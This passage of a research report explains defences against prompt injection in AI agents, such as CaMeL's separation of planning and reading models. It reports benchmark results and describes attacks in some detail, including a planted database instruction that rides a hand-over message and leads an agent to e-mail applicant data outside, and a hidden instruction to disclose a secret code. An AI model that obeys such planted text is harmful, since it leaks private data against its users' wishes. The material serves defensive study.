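In 2023, Willison proposed the dual-model pattern, which separates the text instead. One model plans the work and can call tools but never receives outside text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues turned the pattern into a working system, CaMeL, in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose the manager writes "Find the notes from Tuesday's meeting and e-mail a summary to Julie", and someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to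 send them to an outside address as well.

1. The planning model receives the request and a description of each tool, including the format of its results. It writes a short program: find the notes, have the reading model summarise them, and e-mail the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them as a named value. The planning model never receives their text.
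3. The interpreter gives the notes to the reading model, which can only return a summary.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from, so it labels the summary as derived from the notes.
5. Before it sends the e-mail, the interpreter checks the company's policy. A policy might, for instance, stop text derived from a private file from going to anyone without access to that file. Julie has access, so the e-mail goes out.

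The hidden instruction reaches only the reading model. It can spoil the summary, but it can't add another e-mail, because the program sends only one. If the program has branches, such as "if the notes mention a deadline, add it to the calendar", the notes can affect which branch runs but can't add a new branch.

The check in step 5 is more precise than an ordinary sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits e-mail would also let through a plausible message full of sensitive data. CaMeL can allow or refuse the same tool call depending on where the data came from. The manager's company could label data by its origin to stop the assistant from posting any text derived from the personnel folder.

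### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, and 35 goals that an attacker tries to achieve through hidden instructions. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the original tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo found far better security than prompt-based defences provided, at a fairly modest cost in completed tasks. Later tests by other researchers confirm the security but put the cost much higher for small models. These results come from *AutoDojo* (2026), which used three of the four areas and added attacks of its own:

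| Model and defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Standard attacks that succeeded | AutoDojo attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no defence | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt-based defence | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defence | 63.2% | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL | 28.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
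| GPT-5.4-mini, no defence | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, CaMeL | 52.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the prompt-based defence did not reduce the number of tasks completed, but it stopped only about a third of the standard attacks. CaMeL stopped all of them, but the model completed fewer than half as many tasks with it. Attackers who can adapt their text to a prompt-based defence have often broken ones that seemed reliable in fixed tests.

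Two other evaluations found a similar loss. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In *AgentSys* (2026), GPT-4o-mini completed 63.5% of tasks without a defence and 30.0% with CaMeL, while successful attacks fell from 30.7% to zero. IsolateGPT, which gives every app its own model and memory, also stopped all the attacks in that test, but it completed fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-4o-mini did without a defence. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, by contrast, isolation did not make the answers worse. How much separation reduces performance depends on the tasks and the model.

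Much of CaMeL's difficulty comes from planning without seeing the data. An ordinary agent can open a file, find that it needs another one and fetch it. CaMeL's planning model has to write steps for this into its program in advance. It also needs the format of every tool's results beforehand, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions before CaMeL worked reasonably well. In some failures, a tool returned readings for a different period from the one requested, and the program continued with the wrong data.

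Stronger models write better programs. On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Stronger models also need the protection less, at least on AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark so that a coordinating agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents, and ran 949 attacks on each model:

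| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No AgentDojo attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even in a single conversation, so separation could not improve its result. This is consistent with benchmarks in which the best models followed the higher-ranking instruction about 98% of the time. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because AgentDojo's attacks don't adapt to the model, and a large public competition found successful attacks against every frontier model tested.

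Separation is also harder to apply when the agent has to look at a screen to decide what to do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. These agents used about 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and fake cookie banners still deceived them, even when several models checked the screen together.

### An attack that travels in the hand-over

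The few attacks that still succeeded in the multi-agent tests all worked the same way. In the clearest demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three GPT-5.2 agents its own copy of CaMeL. The user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarising the job applicants. It got the applicants' details from a database agent, had them summarised and told a notification agent to send the summary.

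The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to e-mail the details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent kept to their plans, as intended. But the coordinating agent's message to the notification agent included the summary, which contained the planted instruction. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, and its planning model added the e-mail to its plan.

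The researchers' solution splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. No attack succeeded after this change, but it lowered success on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

The same problem can arise between operating modes. If the assistant in personnel mode writes the opening message for announcements mode, a remark from the complaint may appear to be part of the manager's request and carry the same authority. Separate conversations don't prevent this, so the harness also has to mark which parts of the hand-over are instructions and which are only information.

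### The same task in shared and separate contexts

Few experiments run the same task under the same rules in both a shared context and separate ones. The closest is Lai and Huang's *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), although it concerns pictures. They showed six models 499 unusual images, each with a question and a sentence that misdescribed the scene, and measured how often the models answered from the image.

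In the simplest arrangement, the model received everything at once, with an instruction to give priority to the image. Another version used a firmer instruction. Lai and Huang also divided the work between two calls. The first call described the image, and the second answered the question from that description and the false sentence. They ran this version twice, once with the false sentence visible to the first call and once with it withheld. The table gives the accuracy of the answers:

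| Model | One call, ordinary instruction | One call, firmer instruction | Two calls, sentence visible to both | Two calls, sentence withheld from the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 50.5% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7% | 80.8% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 62.3% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 68.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
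| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 76.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

The last two columns differ only in whether the sentence was withheld. Withholding it helped five models, by 3.5 to 20.5 points, and hurt Kimi-K2.5. Four models did best with the sentence withheld, while Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Instruct did better with a firmer instruction in one call.

Qwen3-Instruct's results suggest why separation can fail to help. Withholding the sentence improved the model's answers, but by less than splitting the work into two calls had worsened them. The second call never saw the image, so it depended on what the description included. A press release can have the same problem if the hand-over leaves out a fact it needs.

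The results also depended on the false sentences. When GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 was 68% accurate with the ordinary instruction, and separation (85%) was barely better than the firmer instruction (84%). Three other models did best with everything in one call. A company can't assume from one test that separation will help with its own model and documents.

An experiment in *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) comes closer to testing confidentiality. The model had to answer a question about one customer while its context also contained another customer's record, which included a secret code and an instruction to disclose it. Without any defense, the code appeared in 3 of 16 answers. When the researchers put markers around the records and told the model that the text between them was data, the code appeared in 9 of 16. When software removed the code before the model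 read the records, it appeared in none.

The zero was almost inevitable, since a model is very unlikely to guess a random code. The worse result with markers could be chance, because the sample was so small. Both models were also tiny, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and current models would probably follow the markers far more often. The experiment does show that a model may not keep to a boundary even when the text marks it clearly.

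*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) tested an assistant that serves several users with different permissions, some of whom try to get data they are not allowed to see. One version handled all users in a single context, and another gave each user a separate one. With DeepSeek's model, both versions kept the protected data from about 93% of unauthorised users. Separating the conversations made almost no difference, presumably because some protected data still reached the wrong context.

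Fan and colleagues brought the figure to 100% with a program that searched every reply for protected strings and blocked any it found. But the test counted a leak only when a reply contained one of those same strings, so the score is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears.

Separate contexts may also help a model judge its own work. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, made the comparison that was missing from Cognition's figures on code review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. Song scored the reviews by F1, a measure that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms:

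| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New conversation, only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1% |
| New conversation, with the original request | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review after a first | 21.7% |

A review in a new conversation was clearly better than a second review in the old one (p = 0.004), but not detectably better than a single review there (p = 0.26). Song had originally reported an advantage over all three alternatives, but it shrank when Song averaged the repeated runs and excluded one with unreliable records. The reviews were in English in the new conversations and Korean in the old one, so language, rather than context, may explain part of the remaining difference.

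### From hostile text to ordinary switching

The strongest evidence for using separate conversations comes from attacks, so the relevance of that evidence to operating modes depends on how similar the two problems are. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, distinguish between obeying an instruction from an unauthorised source and letting information cross a permission boundary. Attacks with hidden commands mostly test whether a model obeys, whereas leakage between modes involves information crossing a boundary.

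GPT-5.5's perfect score on AgentDojo therefore doesn't show that it would keep the complaint out of the press release. The benchmark checks whether an attacker achieved a goal, and here there is no attacker. Many benchmarks can't detect leakage between modes. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) notes that they reset the context between tasks, which erases the earlier material before it can appear in the wrong place.

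Attack results probably exaggerate the danger of overrides in ordinary work, where nobody is trying to defeat the rules. But the manager does want her press release finished, and that pressure alone can make violations more likely. *Loose Lips* (2026) reports that in conversations between agents, privacy instructions reduced leaks modestly, while pressure to complete the task increased them substantially.

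The drop in completed tasks under CaMeL applies least to the manager's case. CaMeL's planning model has to work without reading the documents because any of them might be hostile. The manager's personnel files are genuine, so the assistant may read them freely in personnel mode. In announcements mode, it can read everything in the press folder. The assistant can adjust its plan as it goes in either mode, so using two separate conversations should reduce the number of completed tasks far less than CaMeL does.

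The most useful experiment still to be run would follow people through a day of switching between modes. Half would work in one conversation, giving a mode instruction at each switch, and half would work in separate conversations, using a short form to pass information between them. Both groups would use the same model, rules and documents. Readers who didn't know which group had produced a text would compare it with one written by a model that had never seen the confidential material, looking for changes in tone as well as disclosed facts. They would also need to count missing facts and contradictions, the errors that separation is most likely to cause.
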